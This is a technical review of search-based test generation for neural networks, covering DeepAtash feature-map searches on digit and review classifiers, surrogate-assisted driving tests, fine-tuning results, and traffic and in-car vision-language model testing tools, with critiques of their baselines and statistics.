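Both versions use the same archive, which holds up to 81 digits. While there is room, the program adds any new digit within one cell of the target. Once the archive is full, a new digit replaces the worst one only if it is better. The worst digit is the one farthest from the target or, in a tie, the one most similar to the rest. The program compares the two digits by distance to the target, then by fitness if the distances are equal, and then by difference from other digits if fitness is also equal.

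Suppose the worst archived digit is one cell from the target and the classifier barely misreads it, with a fitness of −0.05. A new digit inside the target cell replaces it even if the classifier reads the new digit correctly, with a fitness of 0.40. If nothing replaces the new digit later, step 7 discards it and the run returns one fewer failure. This makes sense for a developer who wants failures from that exact cell, but it loses usable failures from neighbouring cells.

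### Three ways of measuring difference

The result also depends on what counts as a different input. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared three measures of difference on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

The **raw input** distance between two digits is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. For two reviews, it is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. This measure is simple, but two otherwise identical 5s can be far apart if one sits a pixel further to the right.

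The program runs Integrated Gradients on both inputs and measures the distance between the explanation heatmaps. Two digits count as different if the classifier's answers depended on different pixels.

For the latent-space comparison, a separate network compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and the program compares the lists. The researchers used a variational autoencoder for digits and Doc2Vec for reviews.

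The table gives the average number of failures per one-hour run in the target cell and the cells next to it.

| Measure of difference | Digits, single-objective | Digits, multi-objective | Reviews, single-objective | Reviews, multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 34.7 | 29.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Heatmap | 18.2 | 22.6 | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| Latent space | 33.6 | 41.0 | 15.8 | 26.8 |

(The 15.2 is the mean of the nine individual results. The published average, 19.6, seems to be copied from another column.)

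Multi-objective search with latent-space difference did best on both tasks, but most of the digits it generated were in cells neighbouring the target. Inside the target cell it averaged 16.0 failures, not significantly different from the 17.4 for the simplest version, single-objective search with pixel distance. A developer who needs digits from one exact cell could therefore use the simplest version. Heatmaps did badly on digits, possibly because computing them uses up search time.

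### Tests on digits and film reviews

No data from real use was available, so the researchers chose target cells from DeepHyperion's misbehaviour probability maps. For each pair of features, they picked a dark cell (where failure was very likely), a grey cell (with a failure probability of 0.8 or less) and a white cell (empty but next to a filled one). The dark and grey cells had to contain fewer inputs than average. This gave nine targets for each classifier, and the researchers did ten one-hour runs for each target.

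To mutate a review, DeepAtash replaces a word with a synonym, adds a synonym after an adjective ("good and fine") or repeats a sentence. It lets the number of positive and negative words change by at most five, to try to keep a positive review positive.

The baseline was an ordinary illumination search that used the same seeds and mutations. Zohdinasab identifies it in the thesis as DeepHyperion-CS. The table shows the average number of failures per run.

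| Where the failures were | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, target cell only | 16.0 | 1.4 |
| Digits, with neighbouring cells | 41.0 | 17.0 |
| Reviews, target cell only | 19.5 | 1.7 |
| Reviews, with neighbouring cells | 26.8 | 5.8 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues report that DeepAtash found up to 29 times as many targeted failures as the baseline. That ratio matches a single dark cell for reviews, where DeepAtash averaged 32.0 failures and the baseline 1.1. Averaged over all nine cells, the gain was about twelvefold for both tasks. They also write that DeepAtash did better on every target, but it did worse in two of their digit results. For example, in the dark cell for discontinuity and rotation, DeepAtash found 1.2 failures and the baseline 2.4.

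A large gain was to be expected because DeepAtash spent the whole hour on one cell, while DeepHyperion-CS spread the hour over the whole map. The researchers also chose cells that DeepHyperion had filled poorly or not at all, so its score of zero in the white cells was almost guaranteed. A developer who wants tests for twenty cells would need twenty runs of DeepAtash. For a dark cell, the developer could instead keep mutating the failing input already stored there, which would take less computation but probably produce many near-copies. The study did not include this baseline, so it doesn't show how much DeepAtash improves on it.

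DeepAtash found failures in all six white cells, which DeepHyperion had left blank. Inputs for these cells therefore exist, and DeepHyperion's search had missed them. A tester who isn't sure whether a blank region can contain inputs can aim a focused search at it.

### Fine-tuning the classifiers

Zohdinasab and colleagues then pooled the generated failures for each pair of features and split them in half. They added one half to the original training data and trained the digit classifier for six more rounds and the review classifier for five. They tested the classifiers on the other half and on the original test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

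| Features | Original test set, before → after | Generated test half, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity, boldness | 99.11 → 99.23 | 0 → 99.92 |
| Digits: discontinuity, rotation | 99.11 → 99.24 | 0 → 99.65 |
| Digits: rotation, boldness | 99.11 → 99.23 | 0 → 99.02 |
| Reviews: negative, positive words | 88.19 → 89.58 | 0 → 98.36 |
| Reviews: negative words, verbs | 88.19 → 89.56 | 0 → 99.47 |
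| Reviews: positive words, verbs | 88.19 → 89.56 | 0 → 97.35 |

The starting accuracy of 0% in these figures is true by definition, because DeepAtash returns only inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy on all inputs in those cells was higher, and in some grey cells it may have been quite good.

The final value of about 99% is also easier to reach than it seems. The training and test halves came from the same runs, and the researchers don't mention keeping variants of one seed together. The classifier may therefore have trained on one variant of a seed and been tested on another. Splitting the seeds into training and test groups before the search would prevent this.

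Every generated digit also derives from a 5, and every generated review from a positive one. A classifier that learned to label any odd-looking digit a 5 would score almost perfectly on the generated digits. To rule that out, a tester could generate thin, left-leaning 3s and 6s and check that the fine-tuned classifier still distinguishes them from 5s.

Wrong labels would go unnoticed for the same reason. Zohdinasab and colleagues inspected some of the inputs by hand and found every label correct. But other people who judged digits from similar generators thought that between one in ten and one in three of the failures no longer showed the original digit. If some of DeepAtash's "5s" look like 6s, fine-tuning teaches the classifier to misread 6s, and it scores higher on the test half for doing so. Having people check the images is therefore more important before retraining than before drawing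 a map.

#### Did the classifiers also improve on ordinary inputs?

The researchers were surprised that accuracy rose on the original test sets too. They suggest that the unusual inputs helped the classifiers generalise.

The classifiers may have improved simply because fine-tuning trained them on slightly altered copies of test inputs. The seeds came from those same test sets, which the researchers later used to look for regressions, and the mutations were small. For digits, the whole improvement was 12 or 13 images out of 10,000. The overlap between the fine-tuning and test data also makes the absence of regressions weaker evidence that fine-tuning did no harm. Taking the seeds from the training data would have avoided this problem.

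The extra training could also have helped by itself. The review classifier, for instance, was retrained at a low learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the network and can improve accuracy without any new data. The study compares each classifier only with itself before fine-tuning. It also needed a control, a copy trained for equally long on the original data alone. Some of the generated failures are misclassified by only a small margin, and a control might well get some of those right because its decision boundary has moved slightly.

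### A surrogate for the driving simulator

DeepAtash can test thousands of digits in an hour, but a simulated drive takes minutes. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) therefore adds a surrogate model that predicts a drive's outcome from the road's control points. The new tool, DeepAtash-LR, is named after linear regression.

The surrogate consists of three separate linear formulas. They predict the mean lateral position, the variation in steering angle and the fitness, which is the car's smallest margin to the edge of the lane. Each has the form

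*ŷ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ

where the *x* values describe the road. The program chooses the weights *β* that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors on roads it has already simulated. The surrogate doesn't need to predict curvature or the number of turns, because a program can calculate them from the road.

The search begins with real simulations. After a set share of its time, it trains the formulas on the results and switches to predictions. If the predicted distance to the target is at most one cell, it runs the real simulation and recalculates the road's features and fitness. Only roads that are still close enough can enter the archive, so prediction errors can't put a false failure into the results, though they can waste time or make the search overlook good roads. The search trains the formulas only once, even though it moves on to different roads, and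 the researchers mention retraining as future work.

(For this study, Zohdinasab and colleagues define mean lateral position as the distance from the car's centre to the lane's margins. This supports reading the low end of that axis as the edge of the lane.)

#### Why such a simple surrogate?

The researchers compared linear regression with small neural networks, training them on about two hours of simulated driving and testing them on 40 random roads. Linear regression predicted lateral position much better, with an average error of 2.1 against 26.1, and steering variation slightly better, with 27.8 against 31.2. The neural networks predicted fitness better, with 0.21 against 0.31.

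Zohdinasab and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship between road and outcome is roughly linear. The small training set explains it equally well, since a neural network needs more examples. They don't compare the formulas with a constant guess, which would also give a small error if the car's average position hardly changes from road to road.

#### Where the factor of 60 comes from

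The researchers ran DeepAtash-LR ten times on each of eight target cells, allowing ten hours per run. They also tried plain DeepAtash on three of these cells, and it found no failures in or near any of them in 60 runs. DeepAtash-LR, which uses a surrogate, found failures near all three with both search strategies.

The surrogate may not account for all of the gain. It let the search complete 155 to 313 rounds in ten hours instead of 105 to 133, which is less than three times as many. DeepAtash-LR also starts from the seeds closest to the target, whereas the 2023 version of DeepAtash picked them at random. If the plain version in the comparison still picked seeds at random, part of the gain came from better starting roads.

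For one of the three cells, both axes were structural features, curvature and turn count. A program can place a road on that map without driving it, so plain DeepAtash could have driven only the roads inside the target. A version that did this would be a better baseline for judging the surrogate.

The figure of 60 comes from the comparison with DeepHyperion-CS. Across the individual results for the eight cells, DeepAtash-LR found an average of 3.8 failing roads in the target cell per ten-hour run (the published average is 3.62). DeepHyperion-CS averaged 0.06, or one failing road in every sixteen runs. If neighbouring cells count, the averages are 5.3 and 0.95, so DeepAtash-LR found between five and six times as many. As with digits, DeepHyperion-CS was exploring the whole map.

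Three or four roads in ten hours is still slow, but each drive provides many camera images for training. A developer who needs more variety could run the search on several computers from different seeds.

### Fine-tuning the driving network

For each pair of features, Zohdinasab and colleagues added 80% of the generated roads to the training data and kept 20% for testing. They also tested the fine-tuned network on ten random roads. Before fine-tuning, it had driven all ten without leaving its lane. The search did not use these roads, so this check is more independent than the one for digits.

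| Features | Steering error on random roads | Success on random roads | Success on generated roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, lateral position | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 100% → 99% | 0% → 75% |
| Curvature, turn count | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 100% → 93% | 0% → 57% |
| Turn count, steering variation | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 58% |

Fine-tuning helped the driving model less than it helped the classifiers. The car still failed on between a quarter and almost half of the generated roads, even though these came from the same search as the new training roads.

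In the second row, the mean squared steering error on random roads halved even though the car left its lane more often. Steering error alone would have suggested an improvement. The researchers call the regression minimal because the drop to 93% isn't statistically significant. But with only ten roads, the test could easily miss a real decline, and most engineers would worry about a lane-keeping system that used to complete every road and now fails on 7% of drives.

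### Does retraining help on roads from elsewhere?

No independent group seems to have repeated the DeepAtash experiments, though later tools have a similar aim. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents Detect, which uses a generative network to alter chosen attributes of an image, but it does not replicate DeepAtash. The most useful evidence comes from two driving studies that tested retrained networks on roads that did not come from the search.

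Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, kept the road fixed and varied the car's position, direction and speed. They used their tool, GenBo, to search for pairs of nearly identical starting states where the DAVE-2 network recovered from one but not the other. They then recorded an autopilot driving from the failing states, added the recordings to the training data and retrained the network from scratch.

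They tested two versions of the network on eight tracks that neither had trained on. Retraining raised the average success rate from 8.75% to 32.8% for one version and from 18.75% to 32.5% for the other. This is better evidence than a test on the generator's own output, although one track was a mirror image of the training track and the other seven were altered copies of it. Success rose from 21% to 87% on one track, but each version still failed every time on three others.

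Biagiola and Tonella also retrained both versions with data from a simpler search that found only about one pair per run. The first version still improved from 8.75% to 22.8%, so a handful of recoveries, or retraining in general, may account for much of the gain. The second hardly improved on average, and on one track its success rate fell from 56% to 0.1%. A single retrained network can evidently get much better or worse for reasons largely unrelated to how many failures the search found.

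In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) included the control that the other studies lack. They trained the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to turn at junctions, first on recorded human drives and then in a simulator called AlpaSim. They tested it in AlpaSim and two other simulators, all built from recordings of real streets. To repair its remaining failures, they pushed the car off its intended path at junctions, labelled the route back to it and fine-tuned the network on these recoveries.

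The fine-tuned network completed 23 of 27 turns in which the researchers pushed the car. A control that trained for the same length of time without new data completed 14. On turns without a push, the fine-tuned network did no better than the control in any of the three simulators, and in one its pass rate was about 17 percentage points lower. It had learned to undo the push, partly by relying more on the route it was given.

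Gao and colleagues' result shows that a network can learn to handle the kind of failure it was fine-tuned on without driving any better elsewhere. They weren't testing DeepAtash, and a push is different from an unusually shaped road. But the DeepAtash-LR results don't rule out the same problem, because the only roads on which the car completed more drives came from the same search as the fine-tuning roads.

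An earlier stage of their training did improve driving in the two simulators where the network had never trained. They let the network drive by itself and labelled each position it reached with a path back to the human driver's line. When they trained without these samples, the share of turns the network passed fell by 9 to 15 percentage points in all three simulators.

When the autopilot drives the failing roads from a map, its recordings mostly show a car that is already in the right place. A developer could instead let the network drive those roads and record how the autopilot would steer from each position the car reaches, including those just before it leaves the lane.

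## Extending the maps to traffic and newer vision models

The lane-keeping car drives on a road with no other vehicles, and it fails only by leaving its lane. Ten control points are enough to describe a test. In traffic, a test also has to specify where the other vehicles start and what they do at each moment. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) note in *BehAVExplor* that a complex driving scenario can have hundreds or even thousands of attributes, too many to evaluate them all.

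The car can also fail in more ways: it can hit something, cross a line it should stay behind, or never reach its destination. A collision isn't always the car's fault, because another vehicle can drive into it.

### CaDRE: a map of collisions in traffic

*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies illumination search to recorded traffic. It uses three 15-second scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving: a turn across oncoming traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn. In each scene, it alters the path of one vehicle near the tested car.

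The tool works out which acceleration and steering commands would have produced the recorded path. It then changes each command within fixed limits and calculates the new path. The limits are meant to keep the scenario realistic, but they allow steering changes of up to 22.5°. A car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase steering at 22.5° turns in a circle with a radius of about 7 metres. At 60 km/h, that turn would need about four times the grip of ordinary tyres. The tool's model of vehicle motion does not include grip, lanes or barriers.

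The map has three axes:

- **Steering change:** the average size of the changes to the other vehicle's steering, up to the moment of impact.
- **Impact time:** the moment of impact as a share of the scene's length, so an impact after six seconds has a value of 0.4.
- **Impact angle:** the direction of the other vehicle as seen from the tested car.

If the vehicles don't collide, the tool uses the moment when they are closest. The grid has 10 × 20 × 20 cells, or 4,000 in total, and each keeps the scenario with the highest score. The score is

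- 1 if the altered vehicle hits the tested car
- 0 if it hits a different vehicle
- e^(−*d*) otherwise, where *d* is the smallest distance between the altered vehicle and the tested car.

Unlike DeepHyperion's fitness, a higher score is worse for the car. If *d* is in metres, a closest approach of 2 metres scores 0.14.

CaDRE uses a variant of MAP-Elites that draws new scenarios from a probability distribution instead of mutating one parent at a time. After each batch, it shifts the distribution towards the scenarios that filled new cells or improved old ones. When progress stops, it restarts from a filled cell, preferably one with many empty neighbours.

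#### Results against the baselines

The table gives the share of cells that each method filled when given the same number of simulations, averaged over five altered vehicles per scene. CMA-ES is a worst-case search. GOOSE, REINFORCE and SVPG use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error.

| Method | Cross-turn | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 14.0% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
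| CMA-ES | 18.2% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| GOOSE | 27.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| REINFORCE | 21.0% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| SVPG | 21.9% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| CaDRE | 56.5% | 54.1% | 54.2% |

In each scene, CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the rival that filled the most. Huang and colleagues report larger gains, up to 158%, because they compare CaDRE with the rival that had the highest total score, even when another rival filled more cells.

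The paper doesn't report how many cells contain a collision, but we can estimate the number from the scores. If *d* is the distance between the cars' centres, a near miss scores at most about 0.14, because two cars side by side can hardly have their centres less than 2 metres apart without touching. The total score for the cross-turn then implies 1,800 to 1,900 cells with a collision for CaDRE and 240 to 290 for random testing.

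That is a much bigger lead over random testing than in the robot-arm experiment, but the random baseline was weak. It seems to have drawn the steering change at each time step independently, which causes the same clustering as drawing each bend of a road independently. The average size of 100 of these changes nearly always falls between 9° and 13°. If the steering axis runs from 0° to 22.5° in ten cells, almost every random scenario falls in the same two cells, which limits coverage to roughly 20%. As with roads, drawing an overall steering strength for each scenario first would make the baseline fairer.

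The preference for restarting near empty cells contributed little. In the lane-change scene, it raised the average total score by 7% with one setting and not at all with another. Even without it, the score was well over twice that of the best competing method, so most of the gain came from the illumination search itself.

#### What the map says about the tested car

The tested car had no neural network. It followed its recorded route and reacted only to vehicles within 5 metres and 45° of straight ahead, by braking at 7 m/s² and swerving. Braking at that rate, a car needs more than 5 metres to stop from any speed above 30 km/h. The tested car therefore probably could not have avoided many of the collisions, and a collision from behind may not have been its fault.

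CaDRE doesn't need access to the driver's internals, so a tester could replace these rules with a trained network. The map would still show which collisions can happen, but not which traffic conditions lead to them, because the impact time and impact angle axes describe the collision itself. The map is most useful for retrieving tests. For example, a developer can retrieve a stored scenario with a late impact from the right and little change to the other vehicle's steering.

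In the cross-turn scene, some cells stayed empty because no other vehicle starts near the front of the tested car, which makes an early frontal impact almost impossible.

### BehAVExplor: automatic groups without named axes

BehAVExplor tests Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Cheng and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the other modules the true positions of all objects, so their results don't cover errors in recognising objects.

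Instead of asking people to name features, the tool groups the car's behaviour automatically. It takes each second of a drive, calculates eight statistics for measurements such as speed and heading, and sorts the results into ten clusters. A drive becomes a sequence of cluster numbers. The distance between two drives is

(positions that differ + difference in length) / length of the longer sequence

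If sequences of 10 and 12 numbers differ in three of the first ten positions, the distance is (3 + 2)/12, or 0.42. The tool treats a drive as new behaviour if its distance to every earlier drive is above 0.4.

This saves the work of choosing features, but a cluster number has no meaning a developer can act on. The distance shows that two drives differ, but not how. The tool also recalculates the clusters during the search, so the same number can stand for different behaviour later in the run. To describe the failures, the researchers had to watch them and sort them by hand. They found 16 kinds, such as hitting a bus that swings into the next lane as it turns, or getting into a deadlock with another vehicle.

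Across repeated 12-hour runs in four traffic situations, random testing found 10 of these kinds and the best rival search found 12. The researchers also ran BehAVExplor without its behaviour clusters. The table gives per-run averages over the four situations.

| Version | Failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| BehAVExplor without clusters | 70.4 | 4.5 |
| BehAVExplor | 63.4 | 7.2 |

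Without the clusters, the search found more than twice as many failures as random testing but slightly fewer kinds of failure. A tool can evidently increase variety without named axes, though it can't explain that variety.

#### One score for several kinds of failure

BehAVExplor adds the car's distance to the nearest vehicle, its distance to the nearest forbidden line, and a term that shrinks as the car stops farther from its destination. A low total is supposed to mean that the car is close to failing. Suppose the car hits another vehicle (0), stays 2 metres from the line (2) and stops a metre from its destination (9), for a total of 11. In a second drive, it passes another vehicle at 1 metre, stays half a metre from the line and stops at the same place, for a total of 10.5. The second drive scores as worse, although only the first was a failure.

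BehAVExplor stores failures separately, so it can't lose one because of the sum. In a feature map, however, a cell that kept only the test with the lowest sum would discard the collision. A tester could avoid this by drawing a separate map for each kind of failure, or by keeping the worst example of each kind in every cell.

### When failures depend on a combination of features

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that uses successful drives to find failures. Foresee predicts where the car came close to hitting something, then reruns a few seconds around that moment with the nearest vehicle slightly changed. These short tests take much less time than whole drives. With ten-second clips, Foresee found 94 collisions in 6.4 hours, while testing a clip around every second of every drive found 233 in 66.5 hours.

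They then looked for what the dangerous moments had in common, using InterFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and laser-scanner data in the CARLA simulator. They described each close encounter by its time to collision, distance and relative speed, then used a classifier to try to predict which encounters would become failures after a small change.

Failures rarely came from one extreme value. They occurred at distances under 3.3 metres in one group of tests, when the vehicles were not closing in on each other, and at up to 84 metres in another, when the relative speed was mild. The classifier found most of the failures in four of the five groups, but 59% to 88% of its warnings were false alarms.

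A two-dimensional map handles such combinations badly. Suppose a failure depends on three features with five ranges each, and the car always fails in one of the 125 combinations and never in the others. A map with all three axes has one cell with a failure probability of 100%. On a map with only two of the axes, that cell combines five combinations, so if each has equally many tests, its failure probability drops to 20%, which is too low for a thick border.

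Adding a third axis may not be enough for InterFuser. On a straight course, time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so it adds little to the other two features. One group of failures also had times to collision above 1,482 seconds, and a vehicle that far from a collision is unlikely to have caused a crash within a ten-second clip. More likely, some failures depended on a feature that nobody measured.

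The researchers tested Apollo separately, without repeating this analysis. In 144 tests, Foresee found 30 failures: 21 collisions with objects, 4 with the side of another vehicle, and 5 in which the car got stuck. When another vehicle edged into its lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve and began to weave, until it drifted off and hit something like a wall or a pole. None of the three features would describe this well, because they measure the encounter with the other vehicle. Steering-angle variation, one of DeepHyperion's axes, would probably describe it well.

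### Choosing among many features

With 20 candidate features, there are 190 possible pairs of axes. At ten hours of simulation per pair, searching all of them would take 1,900 hours. A single grid with all 20 features would have far too many cells.

Testers can save computation by running a few searches, storing every test and redrawing the results on other pairs of axes. A tester who suspects that a third feature matters can draw a separate two-dimensional map for each of its ranges. Nikolaidis points out that exact scores often don't matter early in a search, because better scenarios will replace most of the first ones. A surrogate model could estimate those early scores to save more computation.

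Instance Space Analysis instead compresses many features into two axes. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes how the method places tests on this plane so that the features' influence on the outcome is easy to see. The method also draws a boundary around the tests that could exist, so a gap in the map is worth testing if it lies inside the boundary but probably not if it lies outside.

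In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 6,122 lane-keeping tests from an existing collection, half of which were failures. Classifiers predicted failure best when they used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour. This supports the use of mixed maps in the DeepHyperion studies.

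Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues also present the combined classifiers as a way to predict test results without running the tests. But by their own definition, the behavioural features become available only during or after a run, so only a classifier that uses the road alone could replace a simulation run.

The compressed axes are also hard to read, like DeepTheia's, because each combines several features. The method is better for finding which features matter. A tester can then use two or three of them as ordinary axes.

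If a scenario has only a few parameters, testers can try to cover the whole parameter space directly. *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System in Logical Scenario Parameters* (2025) reports 100% coverage of one parameter space, compared with 84.3% for random sampling. Its method estimated the boundary of the target region with an error of 8%, compared with 19% for random sampling. The space consists of the scenario's settings, so it can't show behavioural features such as steering variation.

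### Other searches for varied traffic failures

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, found that a search guided by distance kept producing the same type of collision in Apollo. They therefore search first for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place at nearly the same time, and then try to turn these into collisions. On straight roads, their method found up to 12 types of collision, compared with 6 and 10 for two earlier tools. Their claim to have doubled the diversity of earlier tools holds only against the weaker one. Unlike CaDRE, their method counts only collisions that the tested car caused.

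The search in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a map because it uses named features, which are angles describing how the vehicles are positioned at the most dangerous moment. It groups scenarios with similar angles and keeps good examples from different groups. Two scenarios with different starting speeds can count as the same failure if their angles at that moment are similar. Faster collisions score higher, whereas CaDRE gives every collision a score of 1.

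Javanmardi and colleagues don't divide the angles into cells, so a developer gets a varied set of dangerous scenarios but no view of the regions between them.

### Vision-language models inside a car

Perception tests now also cover vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and answer in words. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tested whether such models can describe the inside of a car. Their tool renders a scene in 3D, so it knows the correct answers. It varies

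- the driver's gender, expression, height, weight, shirt colour and seat belt
- whether there is a child seat, which way it faces and whether a child is in it
- the lighting inside and outside the car
- the position of phones and luggage, and the presence of drinks.

A genetic search changes these features to find scenes that the model gets wrong and that differ from earlier ones. The tested models, which date from 2025, are GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the small open model MoonDream2 and two BMW prototypes.

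When the models answered multiple-choice questions, a scene counted as a failure if at least one answer was wrong. The search produced failures in 60% to 88% of its scenes, compared with 30% to 72% for random testing, except with MoonDream2, which failed on every scene with either method. The paper's headline figure, a tenfold higher failure rate, comes from Gemini when a failure required at least two wrong answers. Under that rule, the rate was 15.2% for the search and 1.5% for random testing.

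#### How they measured diversity

To measure diversity, Sorokin and Friedl converted the images into lists of numbers with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and grouped the failing scenes into clusters. They did not use their named features for this. Their method resembles DeepTheia's use of a network's internal representation. *TopoMap* (2025) also uses a network to avoid DeepHyperion's hand-made features.

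For the multiple-choice questions, the search and random testing covered almost the same share of clusters, between 95% and 100% for every model. For written descriptions, the search covered up to 3.6 times as many clusters as random testing. The search also ran more tests in that experiment and found more failures, which makes it easier to reach every cluster.

The researchers could draw a feature map from the same data without new tests, since they know every feature of every scene. For example, they mention that a BMW prototype often went wrong when a driver in a black shirt wore a seat belt, probably because a black belt is hard to see against a black shirt. A map with shirt colour on one axis and seat belt use on the other would show this at once.

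#### How many failures held up in real scenes?

To compare the renderings with reality, the researchers recreated and photographed 53 scenes in a real car, using three people and a baby doll. They chose the scenes at random from both passing and failing tests of one BMW prototype. Three assessors judged by majority vote that every photograph showed the same situation as its rendering.

For 89% of the features, the prototype's answers were either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. The paper calls this a validity rate, but it counts answers that were right both times as well as failures that recurred. With 12 features per scene, there were 636 comparisons, and the remaining 11% is about 70 disagreements. If the prototype made fewer than 70 mistakes on the renderings, the 89% figure would be compatible with none of them recurring on the photographs. A developer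 needs to know what share of the wrong answers on renderings were also wrong on photographs, and the paper doesn't report this.

### Which of these tools produce a feature map?

Only CaDRE searches for the worst example in every cell of a grid with named axes, and the driver it tested was rule-based. So none of these studies made a true misbehaviour feature map of a neural network driving in traffic or describing a scene.

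| Work | How it separates failures | Feature map? | What a map would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Grid of steering change, impact time and impact angle | Yes | Nothing, but the driver should be a trained network |
| Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues | Plane that combines many features | No, but a related map of existing tests | Separate named axes and a search that fills the cells |
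| Javanmardi and colleagues | Groups with similar angles | No, diverse failures only | A grid over the angles |
| Cheng and colleagues | Clusters of behaviour, named by hand afterwards | No, diverse failures only | Named measurements in place of cluster numbers |
| Naziri and Stocco | Types of collision, with three features analysed afterwards | No, failures only | A grid, and probably further features |
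| Chen and colleagues | Types of collision | No, diverse failures only | Axes such as type of conflict and relative speed |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | Similar sequences of events | No, diverse failures only | Measurable features of each sequence |
| Sorokin and Friedl | Clusters of similar images | No, diverse failures only | A new plot of the features they already varied |
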